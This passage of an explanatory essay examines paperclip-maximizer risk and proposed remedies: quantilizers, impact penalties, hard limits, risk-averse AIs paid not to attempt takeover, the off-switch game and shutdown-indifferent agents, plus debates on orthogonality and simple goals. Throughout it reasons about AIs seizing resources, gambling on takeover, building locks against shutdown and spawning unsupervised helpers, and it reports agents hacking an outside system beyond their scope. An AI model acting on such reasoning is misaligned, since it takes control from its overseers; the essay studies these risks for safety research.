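| Build a maximizer to do the job | 3 | 99.999999 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Buy three boxes and check them | 5 | 99.99 percent | Yes | No |
| Build a guarded factory | 1,000 | 99.99999 percent | Yes | Yes |

The agent buys a box if its target is 99 percent, but builds a maximizer if the target is 99.9999 percent. If its effort also included the maximizer's later work, it would build the guarded factory instead. The numbers are invented, but they show that the reply depends on a tolerant target and on counting the work of helpers. The reply also requires an ordinary plan to exist, which is true of paperclips and coffee but not of Yudkowsky's strawberries. A satisficer, by definition, need not pick the easiest plan, so its designers would have to add that rule. Another way to decide among plans that are good enough is to use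 a quantilizer, which chooses at random from the best fraction of a trusted range of actions.

One reader thought the main problem was the helpers a satisficer might build. A simple way to meet a target is often to build a machine that gathers as many resources as it can, and that machine may keep running unsupervised after the target is met.

### Many wants, one of them open-ended

A real AI might have many goals. Suppose a household AI gets up to 1 point for a clean house, up to 1 point for answering its owner's letters, and 0.000001 points for each paperclip, with no limit on the number of paperclips. The paperclips seem to matter very little, since a thousand of them add only 0.001 points.

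Cleaning the house and answering letters take limited time and material, so if the AI acquired a fortune, it would spend a little on those jobs and nearly all the rest on clips. It might even stop doing the jobs. Three million clips are worth 3, more than a clean house and answered letters together, so if the house contained three tonnes of steel, the AI would have a reason to pull the house down. The programmers could give the jobs strict priority, so that no number of clips could outweigh them. But the AI might then never make any clips, because even a slight gain in certainty that the house was clean would take priority over them.

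The more wants an AI has, the more likely at least one is open-ended. If it had 100 wants and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Wants that came from the same training would probably not be independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Soares's point about subprocesses is a reason to look for such a want inside the system as well as among its stated goals.

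An open-ended goal is less dangerous if each additional unit matters less to the agent than the one before. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can either trade for a guaranteed 10^15 clips or try to seize enough resources to make 10^27, ending up with none if it fails. The shape of its utility function determines how likely success must be for seizure to be the better choice.

| Utility of n paperclips | Chance of success needed |
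|---|---|
| n | More than one in a trillion |
| log₁₀(n + 1) | More than about 56 percent |
| n / (n + 1) | More than 1 − 10^−15 |
| min(n, 1,000,000) | Seizure is never better |

With the logarithm, each tenfold increase in the number of clips adds about 1 to utility, whether it starts from a thousand clips or from 10^26. The AI always prefers more clips, but it no longer gambles recklessly. One of Armstrong's commenters proposed n / (n + 1), which rises toward 1 with each clip but never reaches it. After the first thousand clips, all the others in the universe would add less than 0.001. An AI that also wanted something else would soon turn to that. If it wanted nothing else, it would keep making clips for those tiny gains, for the same reason that it would keep rechecking.

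*Superintelligence 12* says that risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make ambitious investments less attractive. People could also offer such an AI resources in exchange for cooperation. If it wanted only a million paperclips by Friday, they could give it a tonne of steel and a wire-bending machine, and it would then have almost nothing to gain by fighting. No offer would fully satisfy an AI with an open-ended want, although a large one might make it more cautious if the want had steeply diminishing returns.

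Having several goals may protect people in another way. A reader of Armstrong's post argued that an agent trying to reach an adequate level of many different things would find it hard to ruin the others that people care about, because those things are connected. For example, an AI that had to keep farms, rivers and hospitals in good condition would have few ways to cover the land with factories. Armstrong replied that the agent could combine all its targets into one by requiring that even the target it did worst on be met, which would make it an ordinary satisficer again. He is right about the mathematics, but the combined target would still rule out many harmful plans. The amount of protection would depend on what the AI wanted, since a hundred goals for different metal shapes would give people none.

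Cappelen and colleagues attribute a modest concern for other people's welfare to some nation-states. Such a concern in an AI would help more, but its effect also depends on whether it has an upper limit. Suppose an AI cared about people only until they were fed and housed, and about paperclips without limit. If feeding and housing people mattered more to it than any number of paperclips, it would feed and house them and use everything else for paperclips.

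## Ways to build an agent that stops

A maximizer told to make one million paperclips has a reason to keep rechecking its work, and a plain satisficer with the same goal could meet it by converting the Earth into paperclips. Researchers have proposed other designs that change how the agent chooses among its options, change what it values, or only try to ensure that people can switch it off.

### Quantilizers

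Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted range of actions. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), this range might be the actions a human could take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them.

Suppose the trusted range for the paperclip order consists of the plans experienced factory managers would draw up. The AI ranks these plans by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction q of the plans managers would draw up. It then picks one at random, weighting each plan by how often managers would draw it up. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1 percent.

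Let γ(a) be the probability that a manager would choose plan a. The quantilizer divides this probability by q if the plan is in the top fraction and reduces it to zero otherwise, so its own probability of choosing the plan, Q(a), is never more than γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm the plan causes, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the harm the managers would cause. If one in a million of the managers' plans leads to disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per choice. The chance is that high only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 percent. A maximizer would be certain to choose a disastrous plan if that plan ranked highest.

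A quantilizer works even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. It is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer to do the job, because factory managers almost never do that. A programmer could approximate a quantilizer by asking an accurate imitation of the managers for 100 plans and using the best one. A given plan is at most 100 times as likely to turn up in 100 tries as in one, so the limit on harm is the same.

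The limit applies to each choice, and an AI that runs a factory makes many. Over 10,000 independent choices, a one in 10,000 risk adds up to a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1 percent for the managers. The risk is greater when harm builds up over several steps. If a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, and managers take each one 1 percent of the time, they would take all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses afresh at each step could take all three with certainty, if each ranked highest at the time. Choosing a whole plan once restores the one in 10,000 limit, but the plan would have to cover everything that might go wrong in the factory. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

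*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the question of where the trusted range would come from. If the AI's model of the managers makes a dangerous plan look 100 times as common as it is, the limit on harm is 100 times weaker. The survey also warns that lowering q will seem to improve results while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. In the paperclip example, the limit on the probability of disaster reaches 1 once q falls to one in a million, so it no longer guarantees anything. Yudkowsky's identical strawberries would need a q at least that small, since practically no plan a human would draw up today could produce them.

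A quantilizer also has no special reason to pass its rule on to the machines it builds. Its safety comes from a range in which seizing power is rare, not from choosing at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to quantilizers whose range treats every available option as equally likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizing agent in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves between squares. Some squares had a true reward of 0.9, while one faulty square displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. In one set of runs, an ordinary learning agent averaged a displayed reward of 0.92 but a true reward below 0.01. The quantilizing agent earned about as much displayed reward and far more true reward, though its results varied more. It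 often settled on a good square because it didn't require the highest displayed reward.

### Impact penalties

An agent with an impact penalty still maximizes its score, but it loses points for changing the world. It is hard to measure that change without listing everything people care about.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent according to how many states of the world it has made harder to reach, compared with some baseline. Moving a crate adds almost no penalty, because the agent can move it back. Melting down a unique machine adds a larger penalty, because the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the machine.

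Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designers pick some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. The agent's score for an action a is then, leaving out a scaling factor,

R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|

R(a) is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The vertical bars mean that the rule penalises gains in ability as much as losses, whereas relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses. Seizing a steelworks makes the agent better at nearly everything, so this rule penalises it heavily.

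With invented numbers for the paperclip order, and λ = 0.01, the scores might be as follows.

| Action | Chance of filling the order | Total change in abilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a tonne of steel | 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.997 |
| Seize a steelworks | 0.9999 | 120 | −0.2001 |

The agent buys the steel. It would do nothing if λ were 5 or more, and it would seize the steelworks if λ were below about 0.0000075. Designers would have a wide range of safe settings because the takeover changes the agent's abilities much more than the purchase does. The range would be much narrower, or there would be none, for a task that needed powerful new technology.

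Turner reports tests in gridworlds and in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. The agents completed their tasks with fewer side effects, and in the Game of Life worlds they did so without losing performance. The method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, probably because damage such as a broken machine interferes with most goals, including the one the designers failed to write down. Turner doesn't claim that the method reliably prevents power-seeking.

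Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice gives the agent a bad incentive. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, including by using up their paperclips. If the baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, the delivered clips count as a difference, and the agent could lower its penalty by destroying them after it gets credit for the order. Turner's formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason to destroy the clips. But it gives the agent no reason to halt a harmful process it has already started, because the process would continue if the agent did nothing.

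Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example while the agent is pouring molten steel. And since Turner's penalty is based on what the agent itself could achieve, the agent might avoid the penalty by building a second machine that it doesn't control, much like the "child agent" in Soares's cauldron example.

### Limits on time, effort and scope

A hard limit removes options instead of penalizing them. The owners of the paperclip AI could give it a tonne of wire, a fixed amount of electricity and one week, and forbid it to act outside the factory. They could also limit it to two rechecks, so that it would stop after the second however useful a third would be.

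The AI would probably use its whole electricity allowance, since it gains nothing by leaving some unused. That is harmless if the allowance is small, but the owners have to know beforehand roughly how much the job needs. They also have to decide whose activity counts toward the limit, which is as hard as deciding whose activity counts toward a penalty.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists time-bounded utility functions among the existing proposals. An AI whose utility depends only on the paperclips that exist at midnight on Friday has no reason to care what happens on Saturday, so it could dump waste that will leak over the weekend. If its only machine breaks down on Friday evening, even a 1 percent chance of stealing a million clips is better than certain failure, and punishment next week won't deter it.

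Limits on scope can apply to an agent's side effects instead of its actions. MIRI describes a version of Taylor's design, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the agent has to keep its impact low only within a specified domain. The paperclip AI might be free to rearrange the factory but have to leave the town's water supply alone. This protects only the domains that somebody thought to specify.

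### Goals with a target level

Capping the utility function at one million paperclips makes any surplus worthless to the agent. Designers could also penalize the surplus by using U(n) = −|n − 1,000,000|, where n is the number of paperclips. The highest score is then 0, at exactly one million, and ten paperclips too many are as bad as ten too few. Living things regulate body temperature and blood sugar in roughly this way.

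Suppose the AI isn't sure how many good clips it has made. Another clip moves it closer to the target if it is still short and further away otherwise, so it stops once the chance that it is short falls to 50% or less.

Punishing excess therefore prevents overproduction, but it doesn't prevent rechecking, since Bostrom's AI, which wanted exactly one million clips, already had a goal of this type. One remedy is to give effort a target as well:

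U = −((n − 1,000,000)/1,000)² − (e − 1)²

Here e is the electricity used, as a multiple of the normal amount for the job. Using ten times the normal amount lowers the score by 81 points, while an error of ten clips lowers it by 0.0001, so the AI would leave a small error alone. Squaring penalises large misses far more than small ones, which favours plans that do tolerably well on every target.

A target can also give an AI a reason to control its surroundings. If n counted all the paperclips in the world, this AI would have to destroy billions of them. Even if n counts only the clips in the order, the AI has a reason to stop anyone from adding to the pile or taking from it, and to prevent a power cut before it finishes. The BioBlue experiments gave language models target-level goals as instructions, which differs from building an agent whose choice rule has this form.

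### Diminishing returns and aversion to risk

Diminishing returns make an AI less willing to gamble, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, applies this idea to money and other resources. It recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly returns diminish. Owners could then pay a misaligned AI to cooperate.

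Suppose the AI working on the million-clip order privately wants paperclips of its own and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If it were neutral about risk, its owners would have to offer it more than half the universe not to try. With α = 0.01, they need to offer only about $394, even if the AI thinks there is just a 51 percent chance that they will pay. The $394 has a utility of about 0.9806 and the whole universe has a utility of 1, so the offer's expected utility is 0.51 × 0.9806, or about 0.5001, slightly more than the 0.5 expected from attempting a takeover. As a wage, the $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

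The deal fails if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than its owners are to pay. Forethought accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might think so, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. A very high α is also a problem, because the AI might prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394. If an AI with this kind of risk aversion cared only about human welfare, it might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of some terrible future. Forethought advises against combining such risk aversion with that goal.

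Developers can't train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope it behaves the same way when the stakes are enormous. Forethought says its first experiments on language models found that risk aversion carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" from low stakes to astronomical ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to instil risk aversion in Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, using a written description of the model's character. The models showed risk aversion in situations unlike those in training, and the amount of training text mattered far more than any other factor tested. It remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to get an AI to cooperate by offering it rewards. Both sets of experiments had models choose among described gambles,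 which is weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a real chance of taking over.

Some other work on "risk-averse" language models concerns the risk of harmful output. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose users can choose how strongly it avoids rare but severely harmful text. This doesn't change how much the model values resources.

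Risk aversion has a practical advantage over quantilization. An agent with diminishing returns is still an expected-utility maximizer, and developers can reward it for choosing the right gamble. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one of the proposal's authors called training a quantilizer an open problem.

### Uncertainty about the objective

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published the off-switch game, a mathematical version of Russell's suggestion that a robot should be unsure what people want. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know how much its plan is worth to them. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

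Let X be the plan's value to the person. Acting at once is worth E[X] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the plan only when X is positive, waiting is worth E[max(X, 0)]. Waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative, because max(X, 0) is never below X or 0.

Suppose the AI has a plan for making a million paperclips from steel in the yard. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to its owner, and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50 because the owner needs the steel for something else. Acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and waiting is worth 9. The AI therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone.

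The advantage of waiting shrinks if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 9 − 14ε, which is still better than acting if ε is below about 36 percent. But if the AI becomes 99.9 percent sure that the plan is good, it should wait only if the owner errs less than about 0.5 percent of the time. So an AI that learns a lot about its owner, or wrongly thinks it has, may stop deferring.

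An ordinary paperclip maximizer wouldn't defer to its owner even at the start. It may be unsure how to make the most clips, but its owner's wish to stop it is little evidence of how to do that. The result depends on the AI already having the goal of satisfying human preferences, as it does in the game that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses to model shutdown.

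Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks a moderate concern for people would be enough to make an AI accept shutdown. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and an AI that cares about disasters should take it seriously. He compares this with his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. He adds that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. This is a fair reply to the assumption that an imperfectly aligned AI must ignore requests, but it doesn't help with an AI whose only final goal is paperclips.

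### An agent with no preference about when it is shut down

Cullen and colleagues also mention proposals to make shutdown the agent's final goal. The owners would switch the AI off once it had delivered a million clips, so it would make the clips in order to get switched off. But it may find a quicker way, such as frightening its owners into pressing the button.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. The agent has preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Suppose the paperclip AI could be shut down on Monday or on Friday. It prefers making 200,000 clips by Monday to making 150,000, and making a million by Friday to making 800,000. It has no preference between any life that ends on Monday and any life that ends on Friday, which in Thornley's usage means that it would choose between them at random.

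This is different from valuing the two lives equally. An agent that valued them equally would switch to the Friday life if that life included one more clip, whereas Thornley's agent would not switch however much the Friday life improved. No single utility function can represent such preferences. Thornley points out that people have milder versions of them. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after somebody adds chocolate chips to the mint.

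Thornley proves that when the outcome is uncertain, an agent of this kind that meets some further conditions ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the owners will shut the AI down on Monday. The AI could use the steel for 10,000 paperclips to build a lock that reduces this chance to 1 percent.

| | Clips if shut down on Monday | Clips if shut down on Friday | Expected clips | Sum that Thornley's agent compares |
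|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Lock | 190,000 | 990,000 | 982,000 | 1,180,000 |

Unlike a maximizer, Thornley's agent doesn't build the lock, because for any given shutdown time, it would make fewer clips with the lock than without it. It acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down.

The developers don't have to get the agent's other goals right, since the reasoning holds even if all it wants is paperclips. The agent would let people stop it, but it wouldn't stop by itself after a million clips, so people would have to notice that they needed to step in. Thornley presents the design as a third line of defence, behind training the agent to do what people want and training it not to resist shutdown.

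Philosophers have long worried that agents with gaps in their preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off, and such an agent might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. A commenter on a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* asked about the agent building helpers. According to the reply, the design doesn't rule out building new agents, but exact copies would share the original's indifference to shutdown, and the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

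Thorstad objects that the design sacrifices too much performance. If pressing a button gives an agent more time and a thousand times as many coins, it should press the button, but an agent trained to choose at random between short and long lives presses it only half the time. Thornley would answer that random choice matters only when the agent can fix its lifespan exactly. In the real world, every option leaves some chance of early and late shutdown, and the agent then pursues its goal in the normal way. The design would still lose some performance. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, the agent has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge.

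The training method puts an agent through a series of situations that look identical to it, and gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same lifespan. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose at random. Thornley et al. first tested this on simple agents in gridworlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents on boards of up to 25 squares, where the agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. On boards they had never seen, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between lifespans. For a given lifespan, they also collected 11 to 18 percent more of the available coins than agents with ordinary rewards.

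The later version reports tests on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's probability of choosing the longer life fell from 99.5 percent before training to 48.7 percent afterwards. The researchers also gave both models a new kind of choice, in which a model could make early shutdown less likely but would score lower whatever the shutdown time. The average probability of interfering with shutdown fell from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every lifespan.

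These results are encouraging for small models, although the remaining 30 percent is still well above zero. The researchers measured the probabilities that the models assigned to written options, and did not try to switch the models off in the middle of a job.

### Whether competition would favour agents without limits

A company choosing among these designs today would have little evidence to guide it. The reported experiments on quantilizers and attainable utility preservation used small simulated worlds. The off-switch result is a theorem about an idealised robot. Researchers have tried risk aversion and Thornley's proposal on language models, but only on small or medium-sized ones answering questions about hypothetical choices.

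The company would also have rivals. Turner imagines a laboratory whose safety experts have doubts about a new system. Their worries seem hypothetical next to the certain gains from releasing it, and a rival may go ahead even if this laboratory holds back. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue more generally that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety. They propose replacing optimisation with satisficing and capping resource use, as part of a shift away from economic growth as a goal.

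The strength of this pressure depends on how much a limit reduces performance. A customer who wants a million paperclips loses nothing if the AI stops at a million, and would not want an AI that might seize a steelworks. Forethought's wage of 10 cents a day is about 0.1 percent of what leading companies charge for the same amount of work by their best models. Cullen and colleagues' agents learned about as quickly as ordinary ones. Quantilizers look more vulnerable, because a firm can outperform its rival just by lowering q, and the added risk may not show for years.

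Limits would be a greater disadvantage when the task is open-ended, such as making as much profit as possible. Forethought expects risk-averse AIs to avoid risky investments and counts this as a safety benefit, since it keeps them from growing rich enough to take over. But less cautious AIs could then end up owning more. A fund that grows by 12 percent a year becomes about 30 times larger in 30 years, compared with less than three times larger at 3 percent.

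Reckless agents often fail. Suppose 1,000 AIs each take a gamble every year that doubles their wealth nine times out of ten and ruins them otherwise. After 30 years only about 42 would be left, but each would have a billion times its original wealth, if there were that much to win. Most owners would do badly with such an agent, so they have a reason to prefer a cautious one, but the few survivors would still own nearly everything. Owners' self-interest therefore protects other people only when an agent mainly harms its owner. Preventing other harms would require a law or an agreement among developers.

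## Whether training would give an AI such a goal

Quantilizers, impact penalties and payments to risk-averse AIs are precautions against an AI with the wrong goal. Nobody would need them against a paperclip maximizer if a very intelligent mind could not want paperclips above all else, or if training never produced such a goal.

### Whether a very intelligent AI could want only paperclips

According to the orthogonality thesis, a very capable AI could have a trivial goal. One argument for the thesis, which Yudkowsky has made with a story about aliens, starts with somebody offering humanity a million dollars for every new paperclip. If the offer were credible, engineers would soon draw up plans to make trillions. They would not need to like paperclips, and their plans would work just as well for an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake. An AI that could draw up the same plans, and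 always carried out the one that yielded the most paperclips, would be as good an engineer as they are and have a trivial final goal.

The thesis covers "almost" any goal because an AI that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and no AI can have a goal too complicated to fit in its memory. Neither exception applies to making paperclips.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who fear a paperclip maximizer use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that AI will outsmart humanity, they mean human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether a goal is worth having. When they claim that such an AI might still want only paperclips, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think that a generally intelligent AI could question its goal,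 and that there is little reason to think an AI with only instrumental intelligence could overpower everybody.

A defender of the thesis can accept that the AI would question its goal. The AI would still need a standard for judging the goal, and Bostrom argued that it would use the goal it already had. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might answer that a clever enough mind would discover a better standard. But the discovery would also have to move the AI to act, and many people accept a moral argument and then ignore it. The other half of the objection depends on which abilities an AI would need to overpower people. Designing weapons, breaking into computers and persuading people all seem to be matters of finding means to an end, although nobody has shown that a system could do them at a superhuman level without also becoming inclined to revise its aims. The thesis seems right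 as a claim about which minds are possible.

The psychologist Steven Pinker treats goals as separate from intelligence, so he doesn't expect a clever machine to want to dominate anyone. He finds it absurd that an AI smart enough to take over the world would misunderstand a simple order. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a related objection in 2014. He considered an AI that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip because its makers asked it to make people happy. The AI would know that the plan horrified the people it was supposed to help. To go ahead, it would have to treat its own reasoning as infallible despite overwhelming evidence that it had made a mistake. Loosemore doubts that a machine that reasoned so badly could ever become superintelligent.

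These objections apply to an AI whose goal is to do what its makers meant. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips could know what its makers meant and still not aim to do it, just as a salesman may understand that a customer wants a cheap phone and sell them an expensive one. The horror of Loosemore's patients is evidence that the programmers made a mistake, but it gives the AI a reason to stop only if the AI shares the programmers' goals.

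In one recent example, AI agents understood what people intended and acted against it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), quotes a justification that OpenAI's agents reportedly gave for hacking an outside system. They noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible and that their peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." This supports the distinction between understanding a wish and sharing it. It is much weaker evidence that training would give an AI a trivial final goal, because the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task people had given them. Acemoglu blames the use of narrow measures of success in training, and sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control.

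Pinker's side has a better reply now than it had in 2003. In the original story, the AI has its goal first and learns what people mean later, when it may already be too strong to correct. Developers now train a model on human writing first, so it learns a great deal about what people mean before anyone trains it to pursue anything. They then reward it for answers that people judge helpful, so a model that took every request literally would score badly. This makes the careless factory owner scenario much less plausible. Inner misalignment is still possible, because a model with some other goal could also give helpful answers as long as they served that goal.

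### Ngo's argument for simple goals

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a direct argument that training might give AIs squiggle-like goals. The first premise is that as AIs become more intelligent, their representations become more compressed. A representation is whatever inside the system stands for something in the world, and a compressed one captures the same facts with less information, as the law of gravity can replace long tables of planetary positions. The second premise is that the simplest goals resemble the goal of making as many squiggles as possible. An AI has to represent its goals, so these would be compressed too, and more intelligent AIs would tend towards squiggle-like goals. Ngo allows that the first premise may not hold for arbitrarily intelligent AIs.

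The second premise depends on whether an agent can score a goal piece by piece. Over space, this means that

V(world) = Σ v(c)

where the sum runs over small volumes of space c, and v(c) scores each volume without reference to its neighbours. Freedom and justice do not fit this formula, since nobody could tell from a cubic nanometre of somebody's arm whether that person was free. A molecular squiggle does fit. The agent might also score each moment separately and add up the scores over time, and it might score each possible world separately and add them up by probability, as a maximizer of expected utility does.

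If a goal of this form scores each volume of space independently of the others, the arrangement that scores highest in one place, for a given amount of matter and energy, scores highest everywhere. The best world under that goal is then a single pattern repeated as often as resources allow. Somebody who wanted thriving towns could not choose what to put in each place separately, because houses are worth little without farms, water and other houses nearby.

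Ngo compares this with hedonic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Some people who hold it are at least partly attracted to filling space with "hedonium", matter arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Ngo thinks this suggests that a mind that simplifies its values can end up with a similar goal. Readers objected that only a small minority of philosophers favour hedonium, and that even they probably still listen to complicated music and raise families.

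Readers also disputed the step from simpler beliefs to simpler goals. One argued that when an AI's picture of the world improves, its goal should carry over into the new picture as faithfully as possible. Ngo replied that beliefs and goals are not cleanly separate. He said that in humans, wanting something is often close to a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, and that his own brain tries to simplify his moral goals much as it simplifies his beliefs. The reader said that each gain in wisdom had instead left them caring about more intricate things.

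Another reader said that a dog is more intelligent than a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and has more complicated goals, and that a human has more complicated goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind may represent each thing more compactly, but it may also represent many more things. It might notice very simple new goals, but it would also notice complicated new ones.

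A further objection is that "simple" can mean different things. In the later layers of an image-recognition network, a single unit may respond to dogs. The unit is a compact label, but it covers a large part of the picture and takes many calculations to produce. An AI that wanted more of whatever activated its dog unit would have a goal that was very short in its own terms but enormously complicated in terms of atoms. Ngo answered that the representation of a dog should include the units for fur, mouth and nose on which the dog unit depends. That seems fair, but if everything the unit depends on counts, it is unclear whether more intelligent systems have simpler representations overall.

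A large network also would not need a simple goal in order to save space. Describing a squiggle of 1,000 atoms, at 30 bits for each atom's element and position, takes about 4 kilobytes. A network with a trillion two-byte weights occupies two terabytes, so a goal a million times longer than the squiggle would fill about 0.2 percent of it. Training may favour simple solutions for other reasons, but one of Ngo's readers pointed out that for an AI trained to turn digital inputs into digital outputs, goals about those outputs might be simpler than any goal about arrangements of matter.

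Ngo's second premise seems more plausible than his first. If an AI's goals became extremely simple, it is reasonable to guess that they would favour a repeated pattern. Ngo gives much less reason to expect that the goals would become so simple.

### Why the objects would be small

In a comment on Ngo's argument, Yudkowsky repeated that if each object scores the same, tiny objects give the most value per gram. He expects this to hold for a wide variety of utility functions. He compared it to how people avoid using far more resources than their fun requires, such as by buying a cookie for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars.

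This holds only for some ways of scoring. Suppose the AI has M kilograms of matter, each object takes m kilograms, and an object of that size scores v(m). The total is then

(M / m) × v(m)

With a tonne of matter, the AI could build one enormous object or a million objects of a gram each.

| How each object scores | One object of a tonne | A million objects of a gram |
|---|---|---|
| One point, whatever its size | 1 | 1,000,000 |
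| Its mass in kilograms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The square of its mass in kilograms | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Small objects give a higher total score for the same mass of material when shrinking an object lowers its score proportionally less than its mass. The diamond maximizer slightly prefers one large lump, so it is close to the middle row. The objects can also shrink only so far. If a paperclip has to hold sheets of paper together, it can't be a single molecule.

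Yudkowsky thinks an AI would probably build small objects, but he doesn't consider their size important. It might instead build giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system. His argument that AI is dangerous requires only that the things it builds have no value, even by a very broad-minded standard. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones, so his fears do not depend on Ngo's claim about simplicity.

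Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small squiggles. He answered "maybe 1:3 against", meaning that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them. He added that he had never considered the question before that day, and that the figure didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Shifting the odds by two orders of magnitude either way gives a range from about 0.3 percent to 97 percent, so the estimate is useful mainly as a sign that he doesn't consider squiggles certain.

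### The analogy with evolution

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument about AIs much more capable than today's, with squiggles as one of many possible results. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, leading AI companies say they aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can.

The argument starts from inner misalignment. Many different goals could lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, and which goals the AI acquires depends on details of training that nobody understands or controls. While the AI is weak, these goals may not produce visibly different behaviour. Once it can reshape its surroundings, it can satisfy its goals in ways that were unavailable during training and that may have nothing to do with what its developers intended.

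The book's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweetness helped because sweet foods supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They also use contraception, although they know why sex evolved to be enjoyable. Someone who studied early humans and knew only what evolution selected for would have had little chance of predicting either invention. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's favourite things to be about as distantly related to its training as these inventions are to natural selection.

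The analogy with evolution suggests that an AI could have strange wants, but it fits an AI with many wants, at least one of which may be open-ended, better than an AI that maximizes only one thing. Evolution left people with many wants besides sweetness, and nobody has tried to make as much sucralose as possible.

Quintin Pope, who studies how neural networks learn, disputes the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argues that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so the lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He has also argued that evolution had much less control than developers have, because it could change only genes, which set up a brain that then learned for decades without further correction, while developers repeatedly adjust the whole network directly.

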